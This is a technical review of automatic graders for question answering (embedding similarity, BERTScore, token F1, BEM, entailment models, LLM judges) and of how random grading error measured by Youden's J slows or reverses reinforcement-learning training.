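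If a similarity score depends even partly on wording, it will tend to favour an instruction's reversal over a full restatement in different words. Frias measured how many of the distinct words in two texts occur in both. The share was about 0.72 for an instruction and its reversal, because a reversal usually changes only one or two words, and about 0.06 for an instruction and its restatement.

BERTScore has this weakness too. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write distractors for documents from a summarisation dataset. These texts overlapped heavily in wording but weren't summaries. BERTScore rated the distractor at least as highly as the human summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text, did so in 20%.

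### Negation

Kersting and colleagues used SONAR, a multilingual sentence-embedding model, to embed a 44-word sentence from the federal regulations that says additional funding "may be available" for certain grants. The similarity to the original was 0.96 when they changed the phrase to "may very well be available" and 0.98 when they changed it to "may not be available", so no threshold here accepts the harmless edit and rejects the reversal.

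The harmless edit adds two words and the reversal adds only one, so the scores are consistent with a measure of changed wording. However, this is only one pair of texts, and they are long. In a two-word answer such as "not guilty", the negation is half of the text and may change the embedding more.

Frias tested a program already in use that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. The program raises an alarm if the similarity between the two versions falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, whose scores ran from 0.832 to 0.9997. For example, replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" gave a similarity of 0.9608.

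A higher threshold wouldn't have helped much. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, in the middle of the same range. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58, which corresponds to a J of less than 0.16.

At least one other kind of change gave worse results than negation. The table shows the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than an altered one in each of the two sets of texts. This probability would be 1 for a perfect measure and is 0.5 for guessing.

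| Change to the instruction | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "must" becomes "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| a condition left out | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every instruction weakened from "must" to "should" scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

Despite these results, embeddings can contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had the same word overlap, the two best embedding models gave the paraphrase the higher score with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90, while the model in the audited program stayed near chance. When Frias instead paired reversals in similar wording with restatements in different wording, as people naturally write them, the probability that the restatement scored higher was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons. The samples were small,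 with ten pairs of each kind per task, and there was only one annotator. A grader has to make the second, harder comparison if the correct answers it receives are worded differently from the reference and the wrong ones stay close to it.

A vector can contain a negation that the similarity score barely reflects. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to rank photographs for "a X" and for "no X", where X was an object such as an umbrella. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.94. The researchers then split the text's vector into a part that depends on the objects mentioned and a remainder that depends on words such as "no". Ranking by the remainder alone put a photograph without the object above one with it 68% of the time, compared with 12% for the ordinary score. The ordinary score depended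 mostly on the objects, so the remainder rarely changed a ranking. Comparing an answer with a reference is a different task, but it uses the same kind of score, so the topic could outweigh a negation in the same way.

### Numbers

Changing a number in a sentence almost never changes its topic. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 finance questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", Alice owned 20% in one answer and 5% in the other. A model was correct if its embedding of the right answer was closer to the question's embedding. The models averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

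This is partly a test of arithmetic, since the model has to reflect that 20 is more than 15. A grader has an easier task because it only needs to detect that two numbers differ. In another experiment, closer to grading, Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 copies of a sentence about a shareholder, with holdings from 1 to 1,000, and used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compute the similarity of each copy to the next. Nearly all the scores were close to 1, while the scores for the numbers alone were lower and more spread out. The surrounding text determines most of the vector, so the number has little effect on it. An answer of 413 would therefore probably pass against a reference of 412 if the two appeared in otherwise identical sentences.

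The way models split numbers into tokens adds to the difficulty. For example, "1,100" can become "1", "," and "100", none of which conveys the size of the number. Writing the numbers out as words improved accuracy only slightly, so the splitting is only part of the cause. Embedding scores are therefore least useful for grading dates, counts and amounts, where exact match or a numeric comparison works comparatively well.

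### Names and roles

New York City and Los Angeles are both large American cities, and texts about them have a lot in common, so their embeddings may be similar. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) uses the pair to explain why word overlap beat embedding scores in one experiment, though it doesn't report a similarity for the pair itself.

Their method judges a response without a reference answer. A small language model reads only the response and guesses the instruction behind it. If the guess resembles the actual instruction, the response was probably on target, and the similarity of the two instructions becomes the reward. Wang and colleagues tried several measures of similarity and checked how often the method picked the best of four responses. Guessing would give 25%. The figures are averages over four sizes of the guessing model:

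| Similarity measure | Best response picked |
|---|---|
| Token F1 | 37.4% |
| BERTScore | 36.1% |
| ROUGE-L | 35.2% |
| Score from a prompted 32-billion-parameter model | 31.8% |
| Cosine of RoBERTa-large embeddings | 27.7% |

After reading cases by hand, the researchers suggested that token F1 did best because an instruction often depends on a few exact words, such as a name, place or date. If one of them changes, token F1 drops, but an embedding score can stay high because the sentences are still about similar things. The researchers also pointed to requests that are related but different, such as one for three causes of the French Revolution and another for an overview that focuses on its causes.

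The lead over BERTScore is small, and with one of the four guessing models BERTScore was slightly ahead. The last row is weak evidence about current embedding models, because RoBERTa-large was built to fill in missing words and has had no contrastive training. The compared texts are also instructions, which are longer than most reference answers, but the result still shows that a more elaborate score isn't necessarily better.

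Rizwan and colleagues tested whether embedding models detect changes to names, attributes and relations. Each item had a statement, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that reused most of the words but changed the meaning. A model succeeded if it placed the statement and the paraphrase closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Two recent models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3, were right almost every time when the distractor changed a name. They did much worse when it changed an attribute, such as a colour or size, or a relation, such as who does what to whom. For example, only word order distinguishes the right answer "Brazil beat Germany" from the wrong answer "Germany beat Brazil".

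The near-perfect ranking result means that a correct paraphrase scores higher than a wrong name, but a grader with a fixed threshold may still accept both.

### Missing details

A long answer can match the reference almost everywhere and lack the one detail that the question asks for. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, measured such a case in WebShop, a simulated online shop in which a language model acts as the customer. They took product pages and removed something from each. In one version they deleted products that the customer didn't need. In the other they deleted the product that the customer was about to choose, which made the next step impossible. They then scored both versions against the full page:

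| Measure | Irrelevant products removed | Needed product removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.859 | 0.974 |
| Token F1 | 0.803 | 0.961 |
| GPT-4o as judge of the content | 0.466 | 0.824 |
| Effect on the next action | 0.763 | 0.100 |

BERTScore gave the useless page the higher score because that page had lost less text, so more of its tokens had a close match. Token F1 and GPT-4o, which judged only the content of the page, also ranked the useless page higher, so the problem isn't specific to embeddings. Only the last measure, which Huang and colleagues designed, ranked the pages correctly. It measures how much the probability of the customer's next action changes when a fixed language model is given the altered page.

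That measure works because it accounts for the page's purpose. In grading, the question sets the purpose of an answer, but neither cosine similarity nor BERTScore takes the question as input. Both scores reflect how much is missing from an answer, but not whether the missing content was needed.

### Correct answers with low scores

Embedding similarity can also reject correct answers, although exact match does so far more often. One cause is a difference in length between the answer and the reference. For example, the reference might be "1995" and the answer "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995". If, again for illustration, "1995" in the answer has a similarity of 0.95 to the reference and each of the other seven words has a similarity of 0.50, recall is 0.95, but precision is the average over all eight words, (0.95 + 7 × 0.50)/8 = 0.56. F1 is then 0.70, lower than the 0.84 for the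 wrong verdict "guilty". Mean pooling has a similar effect on whole-text embeddings, because the year is only a small part of the average.

Using only BERTScore's recall would remove the penalty for all extra words, including those that make an answer wrong. If the reference were "guilty" and the answer "not guilty", recall would be 0.95 under the similarities assumed earlier.

The other cause is a correct answer in unexpected words. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus describe a question about whether the NFL or the Premier League makes more money. The reference was "National Football League", the model answered "the NFL", and human judges called the answer definitely correct. The cosine similarity was 0.50 and BERTScore was 0.43. Both are higher than the token F1 of 0, but the answer would still fail a threshold of 0.8 on either metric. The researchers found names the most difficult category overall.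 The models in this test are from 2022 or earlier.

A cross-encoder, a single network that reads both answers together, still makes some errors. The one in this study scored "11" against "eleven" at 0.09, but scored the same pair at 0.89 when the order was reversed.

More recent evidence also suggests that embedding similarity depends on wording. The benchmark *PTEB* (2025) tests embedding models on texts that a language model has paraphrased. Average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets, although the paraphrases were meant to preserve meaning. The benchmark's developers suggest that longer texts are less affected, but reference answers tend to be short. Deng and colleagues add that models treat 8% and 0.08 differently. A correct value in another format may therefore be less similar to the reference answer than a wrong value in the expected format.

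### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Newer embedding models have improved on names, judging by the near-perfect rankings that Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 produced. They have improved much less on numbers. In the finance test, older models such as RoBERTa and MPNet averaged 51%, and newer ones built on large language models averaged 56%. The newer models did best on simple decimals such as 0.8, where NV-Embed-v2 reached 74%. None of the 13 models scored above 52.3% on four-digit integers. Extra training on financial texts didn't clearly help.

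*TabEmbed* (2026) found a similar weakness in Qwen3-Embedding using a different method. It measured the similarity between conditions such as "Revenue greater than 500" and a series of values from small to large. A model that represented the condition well would give higher scores to the values above 500. Qwen3-Embedding's scores often had almost no relation to whether a value met the condition. The paper's own model, trained specifically on tables, did considerably better, so the weakness isn't inherent in vectors.

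Embedding models vary in how well they handle negation. In Frias's tests, the two best models separated reversals from paraphrases fairly well when the wording was equally close, but others were near chance, so it isn't safe to assume that a given model handles negation. Special training has had mixed success. Alshehri and colleagues tested variants of CLIP that had been trained further, mostly on negated captions. For "no X", even the best variant ranked a photograph without the object above one with it only 19% of the time.

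A better embedding model may also not fix a grader. Frias replaced the audited program's embedding model with the one that had done best in the controlled tests, but kept the rule of accepting any rewrite above a fixed similarity score. On the separately written texts, balanced accuracy was 0.433, slightly worse than guessing. The new model could detect a reversal when wording was held constant, but in these texts the faithful rewrites changed more words than the harmful ones.

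## Which grader agrees better with human judges?

To test a grader, researchers usually have people mark a set of answers right or wrong, run the grader on the same answers and count how often the verdicts agree. The resulting accuracy depends on the answers as well as the grader. For example, a grader that rejects everything is 80% accurate if 80% of the answers are wrong.

### The 2022 comparison on SQuAD

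Bulian and colleagues collected the answers of several question-answering systems to SQuAD questions and removed every answer that matched a reference exactly. Raters compared the remaining answers with the references and gave 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples. The researchers used 9,090 of the examples to train BEM (BERT matching), their classifier for answer equivalence, and 5,831 others to test it against existing graders:

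| Grader | Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | Accuracy, tuned threshold | Rank correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% | 0.52 |
| BLEURT | 73.0% | – | 0.64 |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% | 0.69 |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% | 0.79 |

BLEURT is a neural network originally built to score machine translations against a reference translation.

All the test answers had already failed exact match, so it rejected every one of them, and its accuracy is the share of ratings that were "not equivalent". The results for the three systems confirm this. Raters called 38.8% of the non-matching answers from BiDAF, the oldest system, equivalent to the reference, and exact match was 61.2% accurate on them. For Luke, the newest, the figures were 58.9% and 41.1%. Exact match seems to do best on BiDAF, the weakest system, only because more of BiDAF's non-matching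 answers were wrong.

Exact match agrees with human judges much more often when the test includes answers that match. Luke scored 89.8% by exact match and 96.8% by human ratings. If every matching answer is correct, exact match misjudged 7% of Luke's answers and about 12% of BiDAF's. The 54.7% excludes matching answers, so it isn't comparable with results from tests that kept them.

The comparison between BERTScore and token F1 is fairer, and BERTScore did worse. Its main problem was that it ranked the answers less accurately, as its lower correlation shows. A badly chosen threshold mattered less, since tuning it improved BERTScore by less than one point, compared with seven for token F1. However, SQuAD favours word overlap because the annotators and the systems both copied their answers from the same passage, so a correct answer will often share words with the reference.

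This BERTScore also used an ordinary BERT model, not one trained to compare texts. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus tested both kinds of model. On SQuAD pairs with at least one word in common, token F1 had a correlation of 0.58 with human labels, and BERTScore with plain BERT had 0.60. With a model trained on sentence similarity, BERTScore reached 0.69, and the cosine similarity of that model's sentence embeddings reached 0.68. Embeddings can therefore agree better with human judges than word overlap does if the model has learned to compare sentences.

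Their advantage was small among pairs with no word in common, where it would have been most useful because token F1 is always 0. On such pairs, the two methods based on the sentence model had correlations of 0.37 and 0.39 for SQuAD, but only 0.21 and 0.23 for Natural Questions, where 3,030 of the 3,559 pairs were of this kind.

Researchers sometimes report agreement on the ranking of whole systems instead of on single answers. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, several word-overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human judgements when ranking systems on text questions. BERTScore did worse, and its correlation was sometimes negative on questions about images. Most correlations were lower for single answers. Language models used as graders did best there, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. A reward is a grade for a single answer, so a score that ranks systems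 well can still be a poor reward.

### Longer answers

The SQuAD systems copied short phrases, whereas current models tend to explain their answers. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Mistral-7B replied that both were American and so had the same nationality, while the reference answer was "yes". For *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) collected 3,000 such answers to questions from five datasets and had annotators judge whether each matched its reference.

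Their results include each grader's accuracy, its F1 score against the human verdicts and a correlation coefficient. Together, these figures determine how often each grader made each kind of error, and the last two columns below are calculated from them:

| Grader | Accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 28.5% | 98% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 67% | 9% |
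| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 56.2% | 37% | 63% |
| BEM | 82.3% | 13% | 32% |
| Entailment model | 83.6% | 19% | 9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 83.6% | 18% | 13% |
| Entailment model plus string check | 84.5% | 17% | 12% |

About 73% of the answers were correct, and token F1 rejected nearly all of them. BERTScore did better than token F1 this time, but still rejected two-thirds of the correct answers. (The paper also tested BLEURT, but its figures are identical to BERTScore's to within 0.0001. Two different networks are unlikely to produce that, so one of the rows may be a copying error.)

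BEM rejected the fewest correct answers but accepted almost a third of the wrong ones. The entailment model had nearly the same accuracy but a very different balance of errors. Its developers trained it on 885,242 pairs of texts, mainly to predict whether one text implies the other. As a grader, it receives the question together with each answer and estimates the probability that the model's answer implies the reference. Implication, like answer equivalence, is asymmetric. The string check looks for the reference inside the answer, which helps when a long answer contains the exact phrase. The accuracy reported for this combination is 89.9% in the paper's abstract but 84.5% in its results table.

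Llama-3.1-8B accepted 63% of the correct answers and 63% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. But the same model was among the better graders in a test in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026). The two tests used different questions and probably different prompts, so knowing only that a language model graded the answers tells you little about how reliable the grades are.

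Ilia and Aziz hand-graded four language models' answers to 300 factual questions and compared these grades with those of exact match, word-overlap scores, embedding similarity and prompted models. On one model's answers to TriviaQA, exact match was among the worst graders. The overlap score ROUGE-L was among the best at a threshold of 0.1 but middling at 0.3. Embedding similarity also generally did well with at least one threshold. The graders' ranking depended on the questions and the model answering them.

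Researchers rarely check automatic graders against human judges. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on how well language models can estimate their own uncertainty. Of the 61 that used an automatic grader, only 14 compared it with human verdicts. The choice of grader can change a paper's conclusions. When Ilia and Aziz replaced human grades with those of a bad grader, the best of seven uncertainty measures often fell to between fourth and sixth place.

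### Thirty-six models on fifteen tasks

*BERT-as-a-Judge* makes the widest comparison, covering 36 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Its 15 tasks include multiple-choice questions, questions about a passage and mathematics problems. The conventional grader extracts the text after "Final answer:" and then uses exact match for multiple choice, ROUGE-L for questions about a passage and Math-Verify for mathematics.

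The researchers used a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to label all the answers, then had eleven people grade 3,212 of them as a check. The human grades matched the model's labels on 97.5% of these answers. In about a third of the 80 disagreements, the answer could reasonably count as either right or wrong. A person had misread the answer in 19% of the disagreements, and the model had misread it in 17%.

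Against these labels, the string-based grader usually reported scores that were too low. The researchers split each loss into failures to extract an answer and failures to match an extracted one. Some examples, in percentage points:

| Model and type of task | Change in score | From extraction | From matching | Average change in rank among 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 | down 13.3 |
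| Llama-3 70B, passages | −18.4 | −0.1 | −18.3 | up 6.5 |
| Llama-3 1B, passages | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 | down 1.2 |
| Gemma-3 4B, passages | −30.8 | 0.0 | −30.8 | down 1.5 |
| Gemma-3 4B, multiple choice | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |

The same model can fail for different reasons on different tasks. The grader couldn't extract an answer from many of Llama-3 70B's mathematics solutions. On passages, it extracted the answers but couldn't match them to the references. Llama-3 70B lost 18.4 points on passages but rose in the ranking because most other models lost more. Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places on multiple choice, even though the grader could extract an answer from nearly all its outputs.

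Better extraction alone would therefore not help much with questions about a passage. When the researchers used their own grader only where extraction failed, grading accuracy on these questions rose from 73.0% to 75.2%. Using their grader for every answer gave 89.2%.

Their grader, the BERT judge, is a network of 210 million parameters that reads the question, the reference and the model's whole output. The researchers trained it on about a million examples labelled by Nemotron, which took roughly 20 hours of computing on graphics processors. The following table compares it with other graders on nine of the tasks. The first column of figures is the share of answers labelled wrong, and the rest are accuracies:

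| Task | Wrong answers | BLEURT | String-based grader | Qwen-3 14B, prompted | BERT judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (multiple choice) | 15.1% | 15.1% | 88.2% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 55.7% | 55.5% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| HotpotQA (passages) | 29.0% | 29.0% | 75.6% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (passages) | 46.5% | 46.5% | 72.3% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| CoQA (passages) | 23.5% | 23.5% | 67.0% | 80.9% | 88.2% |
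| DROP (passages) | 39.8% | 39.8% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.4% | 26.4% | 94.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 39.8% | 39.6% | 73.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.3% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 92.5% |

The BERT judge roughly matched a prompted model almost 70 times its size and was clearly better on three of the four passage tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the BERT judge, because both its training labels and the test labels came from Nemotron. The paper gives a formula for estimating accuracy against human labels that assumes the grader's errors are independent of Nemotron's. Given 97.5% agreement between Nemotron and people, the judge's average accuracy on multiple choice falls from 97.7% to an estimated 95.3%, still well above the string-based grader's 88.8%.

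### Why BLEURT scored so low

On ARC-Easy, BLEURT graded only 15.1% of answers correctly, which matches the share of answers that were wrong. Its accuracy was within 0.4 points of the share of wrong answers on all 15 tasks, so a grader that rejected every answer would have almost the same accuracy.

The likely cause is the threshold. The researchers accepted an answer if its BLEURT score was above 0.5, but the outputs they scored could contain a long chain of reasoning before a short answer. Such text looks little like a reference of one or two words. In the SQuAD test, where both texts were short, BLEURT reached 73.0% with the same kind of threshold. The low scores therefore show that 0.5 was unusable for these outputs, but not whether BLEURT tends to score right answers above wrong ones. If it does, a lower threshold would have given a much better result.

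JudgeLM, a family of language models built for grading, may have had the same problem. These models score answers from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted any score above 5 as correct. The smallest model was 26.7% accurate on GSM8K, where 26.4% of the answers were wrong, so marking every answer wrong would have been about as accurate. By contrast, the BERT judge's accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds, because most of its scores were close to 0 or 1.

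### Comparing an answer with wrong answers too

Another way to deal with the threshold is to do without one. Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *A-VERT*, compare a model's answer with the right answer and also with known wrong answers, and accept it if it is closer to the right one. In detail:

1. Put every known wording of the right answer in one group and the wrong answers in another.
2. Compute the similarity between the model's answer and each member of both groups.
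3. Keep the highest similarity from each group.
4. Accept the answer if the right group has the higher value.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "It's Sydney". The answer's similarity might be 0.80 to "Canberra" and 0.95 to "Sydney". A grader with a threshold of 0.75 would accept it, but a grader that compares the two similarities would reject it because the answer is closer to "Sydney". All city names have fairly similar embeddings, but this doesn't affect the comparison because it raises both values.

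The researchers tested the method on answers from three language models to two multiple-choice tests and to bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions. People had graded 16,380 of these answers. The best version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.956, the source of the paper's headline figure of 96%. However, this version didn't use embeddings. It used a reranker, a network that search engines use to sort results and that reads two texts together, as a cross-encoder does. The paper tested both types from the same model families:

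| Model family and size | Embedding model | Reranker |
|---|---|---|
| GTE, 0.15 billion parameters | 0.742 | 0.927 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.842 | 0.942 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.836 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.847 | 0.956 |

The smallest reranker beat the largest embedding model, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. The largest embedding model rejected 18% of the correct answers, and its balanced accuracy implies that it accepted about 12% of the wrong ones. The best reranker rejected about 1% of the correct answers and accepted about 7% of the wrong ones. So removing the threshold didn't make embedding similarity a reliable grader.

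The method also needs at least one wrong answer for each question, which an ordinary dataset of questions and references doesn't provide. In multiple-choice tests, the other options are the wrong answers. For bAbI, the researchers went through the code that generates the questions and listed every name or object that could have been the answer. Open questions rarely have such a list. If the model in the example had answered "Melbourne" and the only wrong answer listed was "Sydney", the two similarities could have been almost equal and the verdict little better than a guess.

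Aguirre and colleagues also improved the results by adding full sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is: Canberra" to each group. The gap between the two groups' scores was usually smaller when the verdict was wrong, so a program could flag answers with a small gap for review.

### How the mix of answers changes the result

*Encyclopedic VQA* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2023) compares exact match and BEM on questions about photographs of species and landmarks. Each question has one reference answer taken from Wikipedia. Six experts answered 100 of the questions with the relevant article in front of them, giving three answers per question in total. Another expert judged whether each answer matched the reference.

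Exact match agreed with this expert in 68% of cases. In the other 32%, it rejected correct answers, even though the researchers had relaxed the rules, for example by allowing years to be off by one. BEM agreed with the expert in 96% of cases, was too strict in 3%, and was too lenient in 1%.

This test could reveal few false positives, because people who answer with the article at hand seldom get the answer wrong. Li and colleagues had a language model answer the questions instead. On their 1,688 hand-graded answers about cause and effect, exact match made 102 errors, all by rejecting correct answers, for an accuracy of 94%. BEM made 702 errors, for an accuracy of 58%. It accepted "less" when the correct answer was "more", "Wednesday" when it was "Thursday", and "planet B" when it was "planet A".

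BEM was trained on SQuAD answers, where a wrong answer is probably seldom the exact opposite of the right one. Judging by the examples, wrong answers to the cause-and-effect questions often are the opposite of the right ones. BEM's developers also tested it outside SQuAD, on 300 non-matching answers to Natural Questions, and agreed with 87% of its judgments. However, they noticed that BEM generally accepts answers more specific than the reference, even though a language model may have made up the extra detail.

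### What separates the better graders

The most direct evidence comes from BERTScore and BEM, which both used the standard 110-million-parameter BERT model in the SQuAD comparison. BERTScore compared the model's embeddings and reached 70.9% with a tuned threshold. BEM was trained on human ratings and reached 89.8%. The training took less than five minutes on a specialised processor.

Like an encoder such as BERT, a small text generator can grade well once it has learned from labelled answers. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters was right about 55% of the time on multiple choice when it was only prompted to grade. After training on the same labels as the BERT judge, it averaged about 93%. On passages, its average rose from 69% to 89%.

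Seeing the question helps too, but less. On the answers of one SQuAD system, BEM was 89.3% accurate without the question and 90.7% with it. Adding the passage as well lowered the figure to 89.5%, perhaps because the passage is long and only occasionally relevant. For the BERT judge, the effect depended on the task:

| Type of task | Without the question | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 97.3% | 97.7% |
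| Passages | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 93.9% | 93.9% |

Two numbers are equal or unequal whatever the question was, which isn't true of short phrases.

The better graders also process the answer and the reference together and can treat them differently. When Bulian and colleagues made BEM symmetric, as cosine similarity is, its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.6%. The rerankers' large lead over embedding models in the A-VERT test suggests that joint processing matters, but the two types also differ in their training, so we can't tell from this test how much each difference contributes.

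Labels help most when they come from answers like those the grader will score. BEM was trained on 9,090 examples from one dataset and failed on the cause-and-effect questions. The BERT judge was trained on seven datasets and the outputs of 36 models. It was 98.6% accurate on TruthfulQA and 95.1% accurate on the arithmetic problems of ASDiv, though neither dataset was in its training data. When the researchers left all outputs of certain model families out of training, its accuracy on those families usually fell by less than one point, and at most by about three.

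## What does random grading error do to training?

Even the BERT judge misgraded about one passage answer in ten, so a training run that relied on it would reward some wrong answers and penalise some right ones. Random errors, where the chance of a wrong grade depends only on whether the answer is correct, are the easiest to analyse because their effect can be calculated exactly. Real graders' errors also depend on other things, such as the question or the answer's wording or length.

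### Why the learning signal shrinks by J

Let r* be the true reward of an answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and let r be the grade. The false-negative rate is a and the false-positive rate is b. A correct answer gets a grade of 1 with probability 1 − a, and a wrong answer gets it with probability b. Both cases fit one formula for the expected grade:

E[r | r*] = b + (1 − a − b) r* = b + J r*.

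The factor in front of the true reward is Youden's J. GRPO then subtracts the average grade of the group. The constant b raises every expected grade equally, so it raises the average by the same amount and cancels:

E[r_i − mean(r)] = J (r*_i − mean(r*)).

In a group of four answers, two of them correct, a perfect grader scores the correct ones 0.5 above the group average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. With a grader whose J is 0.62, these distances shrink to 0.31 on average. Training still pushes the model toward correct answers on average, although the scores from any single group may push it the wrong way.

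Suppose a string grader never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 38% of correct ones, while a similarity grader rejects 5% of correct answers but accepts 33% of wrong ones. Both have J = 0.62, so their average signal is the same once the mean reward is subtracted.

(The 38% resembles a published figure that is easy to misread. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* gives 38% as a rate of false negatives, but the number is the share of rejected answers that were correct. If a checker rejects half of all answers and never accepts a wrong one, that share corresponds to a false-negative rate of about 28%.)

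Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two graders differ. If errors simply multiplied every reward by 0.62, the division would undo the shrinkage. But each grade is still 0 or 1, so random errors bring the average grades of correct and wrong answers closer together without reducing the spread of the grades to match. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

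J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = b + Jc.

Here c is the share of correct answers and q the share of accepted ones. The formula holds for large groups, in which the grades are almost never all equal. The table gives the average update as a percentage of what a perfect grader would produce, calculated for large groups and for groups of eight:

| Correct answers | String grader, large groups | Similarity grader, large groups | String grader, groups of eight | Similarity grader, groups of eight |
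|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 38% | 65% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| 90% | 37% | 59% | 50% | 61% |

At equal J, false positives do more damage on questions the model usually gets wrong, and false negatives do more on questions it usually gets right. On the hard question in the first row, three-quarters of the answers the similarity grader accepts are wrong. Without the division by the standard deviation, every entry would be 62%.

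The error rates in Balamurali and Cheng's test give a J of 0.02 for token F1, 0.24 for BERTScore and 0.72 for the entailment model. These figures apply to one set of full-sentence answers and one threshold per grader.

### When J is zero or negative

Rad and colleagues use the advantage gap to predict a whole training run. In the simplest version, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the share of wrong answers w changes over time as

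dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero there is no systematic change, and below zero wrong answers take over. The researchers conclude that random error with a positive J changes the rate of learning but not its fate. As a rule of thumb, they say that J = 0.5 doubles the number of steps needed. The policy does have to answer correctly at least occasionally, because training can only reinforce answers that it produces.

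J can be negative in practice. Frias measured a balanced accuracy of 0.433 for the audited program with a better embedding model. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it was −0.13 in this case. According to the equation, a reward with that J would train a model towards the harmful rewrites.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They graded each answer with unit tests, which run a program and check its output, and then flipped verdicts at random with set probabilities. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time, with groups of eight answers, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems using unflipped verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of those problems.

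| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Truncation may have contributed. The training software gives a reward of 0 to answers that exceed the length limit, and a deteriorating model may write more of them, which would lower J further. The claim about fate remains untested because the runs stopped too early to show whether the noisy ones would catch up.

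At J = 0.3, training with false positives only ended 1.4 points lower than training with false negatives only. Rad and colleagues present this as support for another part of their theory, in which the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives and only 1/t if there are some. That result favours the grader with false positives only, but it applies to a model that is already right nearly every time, and this one was wrong on about four problems in five. For a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the calculation for groups of eight gives an update about a quarter larger with false negatives only than with false positives only, which agrees with the experiment. The formula predicts that false negatives would do more harm than false positives for a model that already answers most of its training questions correctly.

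Real false positives aren't random, but in one experiment they also did not become more common during training while J was positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks with weak unit tests that accepted some faulty programs. The share of falsely accepted programs declined in one family and stayed flat in the other two, though the theory predicts that it would eventually decline in those as well.

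### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate random grading error comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every correct answer to those problems received 0 and every wrong one received 1. When rewards were reversed for 40% of problems, J was 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under correct rewards. Training failed when rewards were reversed for 50% of problems, where J is zero.

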